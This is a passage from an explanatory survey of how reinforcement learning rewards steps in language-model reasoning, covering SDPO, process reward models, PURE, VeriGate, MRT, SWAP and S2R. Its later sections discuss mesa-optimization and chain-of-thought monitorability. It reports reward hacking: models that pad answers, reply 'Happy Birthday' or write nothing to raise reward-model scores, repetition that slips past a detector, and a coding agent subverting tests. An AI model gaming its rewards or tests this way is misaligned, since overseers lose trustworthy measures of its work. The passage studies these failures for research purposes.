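Restarting just before the error was no better than continuing after it. The replacement step helped, but mostly when the model could look at the solution while writing that step. This differs from finer credit because the model can learn from the solution what to do instead, as well as where it went wrong.

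Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct opening of each failed attempt followed by the replacement step. They left out the rest of the solution because including it reduced the number of problems the model solved at least once from 202 to 111, out of 235. Their explanation is that copying complete solutions narrows what the model explores later. They then ran ordinary GRPO, and accuracy on 40 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad ended nearly 14% above the original model's. Because this last stage used coarse credit, InT is better understood as a way to give GRPO some successes to learn from than as a replacement for it.

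### Scoring an attempt with hindsight

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid both the critic and the continuations. In their method, SDPO, the model first attempts a question as usual. The training program then adds information to the prompt, such as an error message or a correct attempt from the same group. A copy of the model, called the self-teacher, reads the original attempt with this information in view and gives its own probability for each token. It doesn't write a new solution. The credit for a token *y* at position *t* is

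A(y) = log [ π(y | question, feedback, text so far) / π(y | question, text so far) ]

If the model gives "Wait" a probability of 20% and the self-teacher gives it 5%, the credit is log(0.05/0.20), or −1.39. If the self-teacher gives it 60%, the credit is +1.10. SDPO also scores about 100 likely alternatives at each position, so it can raise the probability of a token that the model didn't write.

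Hübotter and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. These tasks produced no error messages, so the self-teacher was given only correct attempts. Overall accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO, and SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In chemistry with the OLMo model, they were one-eleventh as long.

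One example is a multiple-choice question, with four options, about how a molecule divides between octanol and water. The GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times and the same calculation four times, and chose the wrong answer. The SDPO model wrote 764 tokens and chose the right one. Hübotter and colleagues reasonably see the longer response as superficial reasoning, but the SDPO model didn't calculate the answer either. It described the molecule's polarity, gave a typical range and picked an option within it.

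Setlur and colleagues' argument implies that search helps little on a question like this, because the model can't check its estimate. SDPO may have removed search where it wasn't helping.

### The same method in mathematics

Mathematics gives a model more to check, and there the shortening did harm. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, began by measuring what a solution in the prompt does to a model's writing. Several of them had also worked on the earlier experiments that trained doubt out of models. They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time. They then counted ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "alternatively" and "check":

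| What the model sees besides the question | Accuracy | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Its own rewriting of a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A full solution, including the chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

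With a full solution in the prompt, the model wrote less and also expressed doubt less often per token (last column, calculated from the other two counts), so shorter output does not fully explain the drop in doubt. The write-up alone raised accuracy to 78% but hardly changed the amount of doubt, which disappeared only when the model had a detailed chain of thought to follow.

Next, they fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written while it could see a full solution. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 800 correct responses written without help. The earlier experiments on removing doubt had lacked this control.

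| Fine-tuning data | Typical length (tokens) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Responses written without help | 12,000 | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Responses written with a solution in view | 2,000 | 20.2% | 65.5% |

So fine-tuning this model on 800 of its own responses did little harm. The large loss came from what it learned from the guided responses, which was to write briefly, reach conclusions without visible reasons, and express less doubt. The experiment doesn't show how much each change mattered.

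Kim and colleagues then ran SDPO itself on about 14,000 mathematics problems. With the same model and a full solution for the self-teacher, accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023, an easier contest. GRPO raised accuracy slightly on both, from 54.7% to 56.0% and from 89.3% to 91.1%. When GPT-5.4 counted expressions of doubt in any wording, it found an average of 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. (These figures are much lower than the word counts in the first table, so the two methods clearly don't count the same thing.)

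GRPO doesn't always add doubt words. Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on started with even more of them, and both methods reduced the number. GRPO cut them moderately and accuracy stayed about the same, while SDPO cut them further and accuracy fell below the original model's. With thinking mode off, the model started with short answers. GRPO quickly made them longer and added doubt words, and its training score rose fast. SDPO made the answers even shorter, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25% to 23%.

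### Penalizing the words of doubt

Less doubt came with lower accuracy in these runs, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with ordinary GRPO, without a self-teacher, and changed only the credit for the ten doubt words. They set the advantage of each of these tokens to −0.5 or lower, even in correct attempts. Responses got shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO.

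The test shows that discouraging these words can harm a model while the rest of its credit stays coarse. Whether the loss of doubt caused the harm is less clear, because the penalty applied to every use of "check", "likely" or "actually", including uses that express no doubt, and the model could avoid it by rephrasing. The result also may not apply to models trained by reinforcement learning from the start, since this model was distilled and banning such words had hurt distilled models most.

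### Why chemistry and mathematics gave different results

Kim and colleagues argue that models can succeed without expressing doubt when the test problems closely resemble the training problems. The 2,400 chemistry questions were of only six main types, and the test used the same types. The programming experiments, where SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, used the same 131 problems for training and testing, although the test included hidden checks of the code. The mathematics models, by contrast, trained on thousands of varied problems and were tested on new ones.

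They tested the explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores while shortening responses by up to a factor of eight. With 512, its shorter responses began to limit its training score relative to GRPO's. Under GRPO, training on more problems led to longer responses and better results on AIME 2024.

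SDPO did worst on new problems after training on the smallest sets, which was also when it removed the most doubt words. Even with the full set, it did worse than the original model. This fits the explanation, because a model that has practised a few problems many times can learn their solutions directly, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues' model did when it memorized answers under a 32-token limit. It needs to try things and check them only on unfamiliar problems. But chemistry and mathematics also differ in how easily a model can check its work, and varying the number of mathematics problems doesn't test that difference.

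### Finer credit or a teacher that knows the answer?

SDPO gives each token its own credit, and it computes that credit using a copy of the model that has seen a solution. Either feature could explain the loss of search.

Hindsight doesn't have to discourage search. Suppose the self-teacher knew only that the attempt would end in a correct answer. By Bayes' rule, its probability for a token would be the model's own probability multiplied by the value after the token and divided by the value before it. The credit would then be

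log V(sₜ₊₁) − log V(sₜ)

In the puzzle, "30 + 4 = 34" would get log(0.20/0.50), or −0.92, and the decision to go back would get log(0.45/0.25), or +0.59. An exact critic would also give negative credit to the mistake and positive credit to the recovery.

A self-teacher that can read the solution doesn't have to try 34 to find out that it doesn't lead to the answer, or check that 8 × 4 is 32. It can therefore give a low probability to the start of a useful test, because the test would give it no new information. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's credit is a biased guide to increasing the reward, so the earlier proof that coarse and exact credit agree on average doesn't apply to it. Zhang similarly treats such probability ratios as stand-ins for credit until someone checks them against what happens when the model continues from that point.

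Kim and colleagues found direct signs of this bias. They report the gap between the self-teacher's predictions and the model's for eight of the ten doubt words, and it was larger than average for all eight. The gap was nearly twice the average for some forms of "wait" and almost seven times the average for one form of "hmm".

One of their comparisons comes close to separating the two explanations. They ran SDPO with the same token-by-token credit but gave the self-teacher only the final write-up of the solution, without its chain of thought. On the DeepSeek model, responses shortened much less than when the chain of thought was included, and the training score came close to GRPO's. Accuracy on new problems still fell below the original model's, but by less. The credit was equally fine-grained in both versions, so the difference must come from what the self-teacher was given.

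The fine-tuning experiment supports the same conclusion, because it produced a large loss without any token-level credit from a self-teacher. Asking the self-teacher to reason from scratch and express more uncertainty helped only a little. When it could see a full solution, the request raised its use of doubt words from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, still far below the 182.5 it used without a solution, and accuracy after training remained poor.

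Finer credit seems to have some value of its own. In their programming experiments, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the self-teacher's scores over each attempt and gave every token that average. This version, with coarse credit but the same extra information, beat GRPO. Scoring each token separately did better, and also scoring the alternatives to each token did better still. These comparisons measured accuracy, so they don't show whether finer credit or the extra information made the responses shorter.

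A self-teacher with the solution doesn't always reduce doubt either. Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) studied a similar method, OPSD, in *Teach Yourself Where to Look*. OPSD also trains a model to match the token probabilities of a copy that has seen a verified solution. On Qwen3-4B, it increased the use of the same ten doubt words by 70.9%. During training, responses grew from about 1,100 tokens to 6,100, and average accuracy on four sets of competition problems fell from 46.8% to 42.4%. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models improved slightly.

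Arib and colleagues think the responses grew because OPSD has no reward for the final answer, so it can't distinguish text that helps from text that only prolongs the reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because SDPO's training objective also lacks that reward, yet its responses shrank. OPSD takes its solutions from a published dataset, while SDPO uses the model's own correct attempts, and that may matter. Accuracy fell both when SDPO removed doubt words and when OPSD added them, so the number of doubt words is a poor measure of how well a model searches.

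Arib and colleagues' own method keeps OPSD's token-level credit and also trains the model to attend to the same parts of its earlier text as the self-teacher does. Because the model can't see the solution, they first remove the self-teacher's attention to it. With this addition, use of doubt words rose by only 4.4%, training responses stayed between about 1,000 and 1,600 tokens, and average accuracy reached 50.8%. So token-level credit, even from a teacher that is given the solution, can leave the amount of written doubt almost unchanged.

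## What would rewarding the steps themselves change?

VinePPO's sampled continuations give a better estimate of how much each step contributes to a correct answer, but only the correct answer earns a reward. A process reward changes what the model is trained to maximize. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each correct step earns 0.1. A correct solution in five steps earns 1.5, while 20 true but pointless statements followed by a wrong answer earn 2. Better credit assignment would only help the model learn to add such padding sooner.

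### Step rewards that leave the goal alone

Some step rewards can't change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999 for potential-based shaping, which Kim and Yun (2026) explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. The designer gives every position *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential. A step from *s* to *s*′ then earns

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

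where γ is the discount. With no discount (γ = 1), the rewards for an attempt with *N* steps add up to

Φ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential is the same for every attempt at a question. If all finished attempts also have the same potential, then every attempt gets the same total, and the step rewards can't make one attempt better than another.

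The value can also serve as the potential. Each step's reward is then the exact advantage described earlier, and these rewards add up to the final reward minus the starting value. Adding them to the final reward doubles the difference between a right and a wrong answer but leaves the ranking of attempts unchanged.

This works only if the potential depends solely on the question and the text so far. Kim and Yun write their step rewards as changes in a potential by working backwards from the end of a proof. But this construction is possible for any step rewards, including the padding reward above, if the starting potential can vary between attempts. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the goal stays the same, and Kim and Yun don't claim that it does.

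### One mistake under three rules

In the following attempt at the earlier puzzle (make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4), the model makes an arithmetic mistake and then corrects it. Suppose the value is 0.50 at the start and 0.60, 0.30, 0.90 and 1.00 after the four steps. The step-correctness rule gives +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one. The first-error rule, which Uesato and colleagues used for their labels, does the same up to the first wrong step, then gives −1 to that step and every step after it.

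| Step | Step correctness | Change in value | First error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 − 25 = 5. | +1 | +0.10 | +1 |
| 5 + 3 = 9. | −1 | −0.30 | −1 |
| Check: 5 + 3 is 8, not 9. | +1 | +0.60 | −1 |
| 8 × 4 = 32. | +1 | +0.10 | −1 |
| **Total** | +2 | +0.50 | −2 |
| Total for the same solution without the mistake | +3 | +0.50 | +3 |
| Total if the model gives up after the mistake | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

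Rewarding correct steps gives points for the correction, though the detour still loses one point. It also gives points for any other true step, so confirming ten times that 30 − 25 = 5 would earn ten points.

Rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success gives the correction the largest reward of any step. If the model recovers from a mistake, its total reward is the same as if it hadn't made one. It still has a reason to avoid mistakes, because it won't always recover from them. A pointless confirmation gets no reward, since it doesn't change the chance of success.

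The first-error rule penalizes the correction, so even with a final reward of 1, the attempt that recovers scores −1 in total and the one that gives up scores 0. A model trained this way would earn more by stopping as soon as it makes an error. A milder version of the rule ignores everything after the first error instead of penalizing it. Both attempts then score 0 for their steps, and the final reward gives the attempt that recovers the higher total.

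### How models exploit process reward models

A year after Uesato and colleagues' study, Lightman and colleagues had people judge the steps of many more solutions and released the judgements as the PRM800K dataset. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used PRM800K to train a process reward model (PRM) that was good at choosing between finished answers. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 42.4% of MATH problems in one attempt. Taking its most common answer from 1,024 attempts raised this to 57.4%, and using the PRM to choose instead raised it to 62.6%.

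Training against a process reward model (PRM) is harder, because the model being trained keeps changing in whatever way raises the score. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek also listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts.

Cheng and colleagues mostly blame the summing of step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all later ones. In one attempt from their training data, the first three steps set out a plan, and the next six contained several errors in carrying it out. The PRM gave the planning steps high scores, so the first step received a credit of +2.54, while the first wrong step received −1.07. A model trained this way learns to write the plan and stop before solving the problem.

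Their method, PURE, judges an attempt by its worst step. If step *w* has the lowest score, the credit for step *t* is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if *t* ≤ *w*, and 0 if *t* > *w*

In practice, the method multiplies each step's score *r* by a weight proportional to exp(−*r*/*T*), then adds the results as usual. With *T* = 0.1, the worst step gets nearly all the weight. In the planning example, a softer version of this weighting penalized every step slightly and the first wrong step the most.

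Here is how the two schemes treat the attempt that recovers, using made-up PRM scores:

| Step | PRM score | Sum of this and later scores | PURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 − 25 = 5. | +0.9 | +1.7 | −0.8 |
| 5 + 3 = 9. | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Check: 5 + 3 is 8, not 9. | +0.7 | +1.6 | 0 |
| 8 × 4 = 32. | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the mistake because good steps follow it. PURE penalizes both the mistake and the good step before it, and gives no credit for the correction. Subtracting a baseline could make the correction's credit positive, but it would do the same for anything else the model wrote after the mistake that scored no worse than the mistake. PURE's step scores therefore give the model no incentive to fix an error it has made, so that incentive has to come from a reward for the final answer.

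With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after about 25 steps. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The same model reached 49.3% when trained with PURE and no answer checking, compared with 48.3% when trained on final answers alone. With PURE, it also reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps that final-answer training took.

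The best result, 53.3%, came from combining PURE with answer checking on a tenth of the problems. Nearly all of its lead over final-answer training came from one contest set of 40 problems, where the combination scored 82.5% and final-answer training scored 60%. Cheng and colleagues also report results from each run's best saved version, which makes runs that later fail look better. But the combination also had the highest average on two other base models.

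### Padding, empty answers and repetition

PURE delayed exploitation of the PRM but didn't prevent it. When the PRM was the only source of reward, its scores kept rising after training step 270 while the model's accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't penalize a harmless opening for having no solution after it.

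Another version of the method compared each step's score with the average step score in other attempts. Among attempts with the same total score, this penalized those with more steps, so the model learned to write everything as one step. The PRM could then no longer judge the reasoning step by step.

The most sudden failure occurred in a run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and also checked some final answers. At step 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and the PRM's training data contained no such text. Training collapsed four steps later. The researchers tried treating these responses as wrong, but the model produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

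None of these habits is search, because the extra text doesn't propose or test anything.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

In VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues use a PRM only for questions that give GRPO no training signal. If some attempts at a question are right and some are wrong, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If they all fail, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps in that attempt. It then subtracts the group's average sum from each of these sums and divides by their standard deviation.

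This is close to the summing that Cheng and colleagues warn against. Agrawal and colleagues prove that their version resists one kind of exploitation: the advantages don't change if the model finds a style that adds the same amount to every sum for a question or multiplies them all by the same factor. But padding doesn't affect every sum equally. When step scores lie between 0 and 1, a longer attempt can get a higher sum with worse steps. For example, the first step of a failed attempt gets a sum of 5 if the attempt has ten steps scored at 0.5, but only 4 if it has five steps scored at 0.8.

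Restricting when the PRM applies seems to matter more than how its scores are combined. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics in several ways:

| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores, for every question | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, only when every attempt fails | 39.6% | 26.7% |
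| VeriGate | 41.6% | 27.8% |

The averages are calculated from the reported scores. VeriGate's lead over final-answer training is about three percentage points. The 20% improvement that Agrawal and colleagues report is an average of relative gains, and about two-thirds of it comes from one contest set. Replacing the final reward with step scores did little harm to a 7-billion-parameter model, so the damage in the table may be partly due to the small model.

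They also trained models only on problems where every attempt still failed after a first round of GRPO. The model rewarded with the product of its step scores averaged 0.51 from the PRM it trained against but only 0.03 from a different PRM, and 1.7% of its answers were right. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two PRMs, and 1.6% of its answers were right. Its steps scored higher with the independent PRM, but this didn't help it solve the problems.

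### When nothing can be taken back

The first-error rule makes sense when a mistake is final, as in Kim and Yun's experiments with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and a single invalid tactic makes the whole proof fail. The models wrote each proof in one go, with at most 1,024 tokens and no chain of thought, so they couldn't notice an error and go back.

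Every tactic in a valid proof receives a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error receive −0.05 and the rest receive −0.10. The program subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's reward and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which normally names the tactic.

With these settings, the tactic rewards mostly repeat the final result. If one proof in four succeeds, its tactics get +0.75, while tactics in the failed proofs get −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from the error onward. The location of the error therefore changes a tactic's credit by only 0.05. The tactic rewards add more when all the proofs fail, because GRPO alone would then provide no learning signal.

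The effects were small. On MiniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, one model proved 57.9% of the problems within 64 attempts after ordinary GRPO, 59.2% with tactic rewards, and 58.2% when only the tactics that Lean flagged as errors got the larger penalty. On a set of undergraduate problems, the figures were 19.0%, 19.0% and 18.3%, respectively. Tactic rewards also made the model's next-token choices less varied, but the proofs stayed about the same length.

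One failed proof shows the difference between a valid step and a useful one. The problem asks for every function that satisfies an equation. The model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the equation and then called a tactic that can't handle unknown functions. Lean accepted the substitutions, so only the last call got the larger penalty, although the whole approach was hopeless. Rewarding each step by how much it changed the probability of success could have revealed this earlier.

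### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues proposed such a reward in *Rewarding Progress*, which uses another model's chance of success to score each step. Qu and colleagues apply the idea to whole attempts within a chain of thought. After each attempt, they interrupt the model, tell it that time is up and measure how often its immediate answer is right. The reward for an attempt is the change in that success rate.

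A useful test can earn this reward even before the model has an answer. Ruling out one of four equally likely candidates raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/4 to 1/3. But in many searches, a necessary step hardly improves an immediate guess, as when the model rules out one of the 1,152 paths in a Countdown puzzle.

In theory, the changes in success rate add up like changes in a potential, so rewarding them needn't alter the goal. But Qu and colleagues' training objective credits a try only with its own change, not with later gains it makes possible. This favors tries that raise the success rate immediately. In the version they use with GRPO, the program cuts an attempt at a random point, samples some continuations that keep reasoning and others that answer at once, and compares their rewards. Further reasoning therefore gains credit on average only when it leads to a higher reward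 than answering at once.

The measure behind this design is cumulative regret. After each try, they take the gap between the best achievable success rate and the model's own, and add up the gaps:

regret = Σⱼ (J*ⱼ − Jⱼ)

Suppose two attempts both reach the right answer after four tries. If the model had to answer immediately after each try, its chance of being right would be 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0 in the first attempt, and 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 in the second. Regret is the total amount by which these chances fall short of a perfect solver's 1.0, so it is 2.1 for the first attempt and 1.2 for the second. An outcome reward scores both attempts the same, while a penalty for regret scores the first one lower because it makes no visible progress until the last try.

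Qu and colleagues used the same interruptions to examine the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In responses with 6 to 10 tries, each further try made an immediate answer more accurate. In responses with 41 to 45, further tries often didn't help and sometimes made the answer less accurate. Qu and colleagues attribute this to training on outcomes alone. But responses with more than 40 tries probably come from harder problems, or from attempts that have already gone badly, so the reward may not be the cause.

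Training with the progress reward, called MRT, produced modest gains. One 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.9% on five benchmarks before training, 46.0% after GRPO and 47.1% after MRT. Another went from 54.5% to 55.0% with GRPO and 55.9% with MRT, while an explicit length penalty lowered it to 50.8%. MRT's responses were slightly shorter than GRPO's, and it needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy. The model therefore seems to have used its tries better, but we can't tell from the shorter responses whether it backtracked less or just wrote less between backtracks.

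### Charging the length to the least useful steps

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) combine a progress reward with a length penalty in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their method, SWAP, cuts a response into pieces of about 350 tokens. After each piece, it measures the average log-probability that the model gives the tokens of the correct answer. A piece earns a reward only if it raises this average above its previous high.

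Suppose the number starts at −2.0 and is −1.0, −3.0, −0.8 and −0.1 after each of four pieces. The rewards are 1.0, 0, 0.2 and 0.7. The third piece raises the number by 2.2 but earns only 0.2, because the other 2.0 recovers what was lost in the second piece's wrong turn. The total is 1.9, the same as it would be without the wrong turn, so a model can't earn extra reward by making mistakes and fixing them.

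The length penalty lowers the reward for the detour. If an attempt is longer than the median correct attempt in its group, SWAP calculates a penalty proportional to the excess and divides it among the pieces, giving the largest shares to those that helped least. A wrong turn lowers the probability of the answer, so it receives most of the penalty. A failed approach that usefully ruled something out may be treated the same way. Li and colleagues apply the step rewards only to correct attempts, so a model isn't penalized in this way for searching without success.

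On five benchmarks, SWAP cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model by 64%, from 9,775 tokens to 3,486, and raised its accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. Spreading the same kind of penalty evenly across the pieces gave the same accuracy with 4,676 tokens, so making the penalty uneven shortened responses but did not improve accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave the step rewards more weight, responses kept getting shorter, but accuracy on AIME problems fell sharply beyond a weight of about 0.4. The model may have been losing checks or alternatives that it needed on hard problems, though it could also have been losing necessary calculations.

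### What rewarding steps did to small models' reasoning

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compare step and outcome rewards directly in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on grade-school word problems. The step reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

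| Reward | Accuracy on the test set |
| --- | --- |
| Steps only | 63.7% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% |

Step rewards clearly helped this model reach the right answer, but they drew on more information as well as assigning finer credit. The step reward used every calculation in a worked solution, while the outcome reward used only the last number. A valid solution that took a different approach would earn little step reward, because its calculations wouldn't match those in the worked solution.

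The paper's results contradict the claim in its abstract that step rewards also produced more valid reasoning, closer in length to the reference solutions. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-rewarded model's responses were logically sound, compared with 40% for the outcome-rewarded model. The step-rewarded model's responses differed in length from the reference by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the other model. They sometimes duplicated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation, and GPT-4o often found contradictions in them.

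The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps did better. 60% of its responses were sound, and the average difference was 3.5 steps. Palandye and colleagues suggest that a little reward for the final answer keeps the steps on track. With 45 questions, each percentage point is less than half a response, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the gap between 22% and 60% is large.

### Rewarding each check and each answer

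In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence on search itself, because they trained the same models with both kinds of reward and measured how well the models checked and corrected their answers. They first fine-tuned each model on a few thousand examples of trial and error, which taught it to write a complete solution, check it, and try again if it judged the solution wrong.

Reinforcement learning then took one of two forms. The outcome version gave every token of the attempt credit based on whether the last solution was right. The process version gave each solution +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and each check +1 if its verdict was true and −1 if it was false. If the model gets a wrong answer and then corrects it, the process version gives −1 for the wrong solution, +1 for recognizing that it is wrong, +1 for the right solution and +1 for confirming that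 it is right.

Ma and colleagues also chose a sensible baseline, comparing each action only with others that had the same history of rewards. For example, a second solution that follows a failed first one and a correct check is compared only with other second solutions in that position, so it isn't penalized because the problem is hard.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Process rewards | Outcome rewards |
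| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks with the right verdict | 61.6% | 74.6% | 66.5% |
| Wrong answers that checks caught | 66.8% | 64.8% | 70.1% |
| Wrong first answers corrected by the end | 6.5% | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Right first answers changed to wrong ones | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% |

Process rewards made the checks much more accurate overall but slightly worse at catching wrong answers, probably because most of this model's answers were right. The reward for a correct verdict is the same whether the model confirms a right answer or catches a wrong one, so the model can gain a lot by raising fewer false alarms. An outcome reward puts more weight on missed mistakes, because accepting a wrong answer ends the attempt and loses the reward.

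But on the weaker Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected rose from 20.0% to 22.2% with process rewards and was 19.6% with outcome rewards. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was almost identical for the two methods on this model (44.2% and 44.1%) and close on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (62.0% and 62.4%). Outcome rewards had a clearer lead on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 40.3% to 38.2%. Ma and colleagues suggest that guidance on each step helps weaker models, while stronger ones benefit from freedom to explore. Llama doesn't fit this explanation well, because it scored lower than either Qwen model before reinforcement learning.

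Reinforcement learning also changed how many solutions Llama tried per response. On the easiest MATH problems, the average fell from 3.3 to 2.2, and accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. On the hardest, the average rose from 4.1 to 5.3, and accuracy rose from 24% to 28%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the number of solutions hardly changed at any difficulty level.

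## Why does it matter whether the search is in the text?

A model that searches can find solutions that nobody showed it, so it matters what it is searching for. If the search is in the text, people can read which options the model considered and often why it dropped them. Researchers need special tools just to find a search that happens in the activations.

### Learned optimizers

This concern is older than reasoning models. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through options, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that earn a high reward. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being the opposite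 of "meta") and calls its objective the mesa-objective.

Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching.

The mesa-objective can differ from the reward. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors, an agent that looks for red things would still navigate skilfully, but to something red instead of a door.

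Hubinger and colleagues also ask when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. In their simplified model, training can do *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of its own searching on each task costs *f*(*x*). The rest goes into tuning the network for *N* kinds of task that each need a different approach, so each task gets

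(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose learning each bit of search leaves a model with 20 fewer bits for tuning to particular tasks. Spread over 10 kinds of task, that is a loss of 2 bits for each kind and a gain of 1, so search isn't worthwhile. Over 100 kinds, the loss is only 0.2 bits for the same gain, so more varied tasks favor search. This is consistent with Kim, Luo and colleagues' finding that responses under GRPO got longer when they trained on more mathematics problems.

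Two more of Hubinger and colleagues' conditions apply to chains of thought. Being able to store intermediate results favors search, and a model can store them in its reasoning text. A penalty on computing time, such as a length penalty, favors ready-made rules instead.

### Does a model that searches in its text qualify?

DeepSeek didn't program R1-Zero's retries, so the model learned to search during training, which includes pretraining. Tree of Thoughts doesn't meet the condition that the search be learned, because ordinary code ran it. The earlier attempt to make 32 is also clearly a search through options.

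Whether the search is internal depends on what counts as the system. The text is the network's output, but it is also input to the network's later steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the text to activations, because training on final answers shapes both only through their effect on the answer. If the system includes the text as well as the network, the search is internal.

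The objective is explicit in this puzzle, since the model has to compare its result with the target to write "Not 32". But the question supplies this objective, which lasts only until the next question. The definition doesn't require a lasting objective, though much of Hubinger and colleagues' concern is about systems that keep pursuing the wrong objective in new situations.

A written search may only imitate a search, because the definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, and a model can write a convincing check without using it. Zhao and colleagues found a case where a model ignored a correct check it had written. In Countdown, however, the results of the model's checks do seem to determine what it does next. The model that needed 24 attempts to make 466 continued after every wrong total and stopped at the right one.

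On puzzles like this, the network and its text together fit the definition fairly well. Whether the network alone optimizes for anything is a separate question, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) calls it unresolved for modern AI agents.

The search looks for an answer that passes the model's own test, which may not be what the reward measures. Suppose a Countdown model checks only whether the total matches the target. In training, this earns full reward because the model always combines the numbers legally. If a new puzzle forbids multiplication, the model may accept an answer that multiplies.

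The reward can also fail to measure what people want. OpenAI gave a coding agent partly finished programs and told it to make all the tests pass, and the agent sometimes tried to subvert the tests. If a model searches for anything that passes the tests, subverting them counts as a solution.

### Search inside a Sokoban player

The clearest example of learned internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to play without giving it a planning program or a model of the game's rules. The network, which runs its three layers three times before each move, solved 99% of new levels at the standard difficulty. When the researchers made it stand still at the start, it solved about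 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which suggests it used the time to plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They required evidence that it forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations where the agent would move and which way it would push boxes. The probes revealed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network started with an obvious route and replaced it when it turned out to be blocked.

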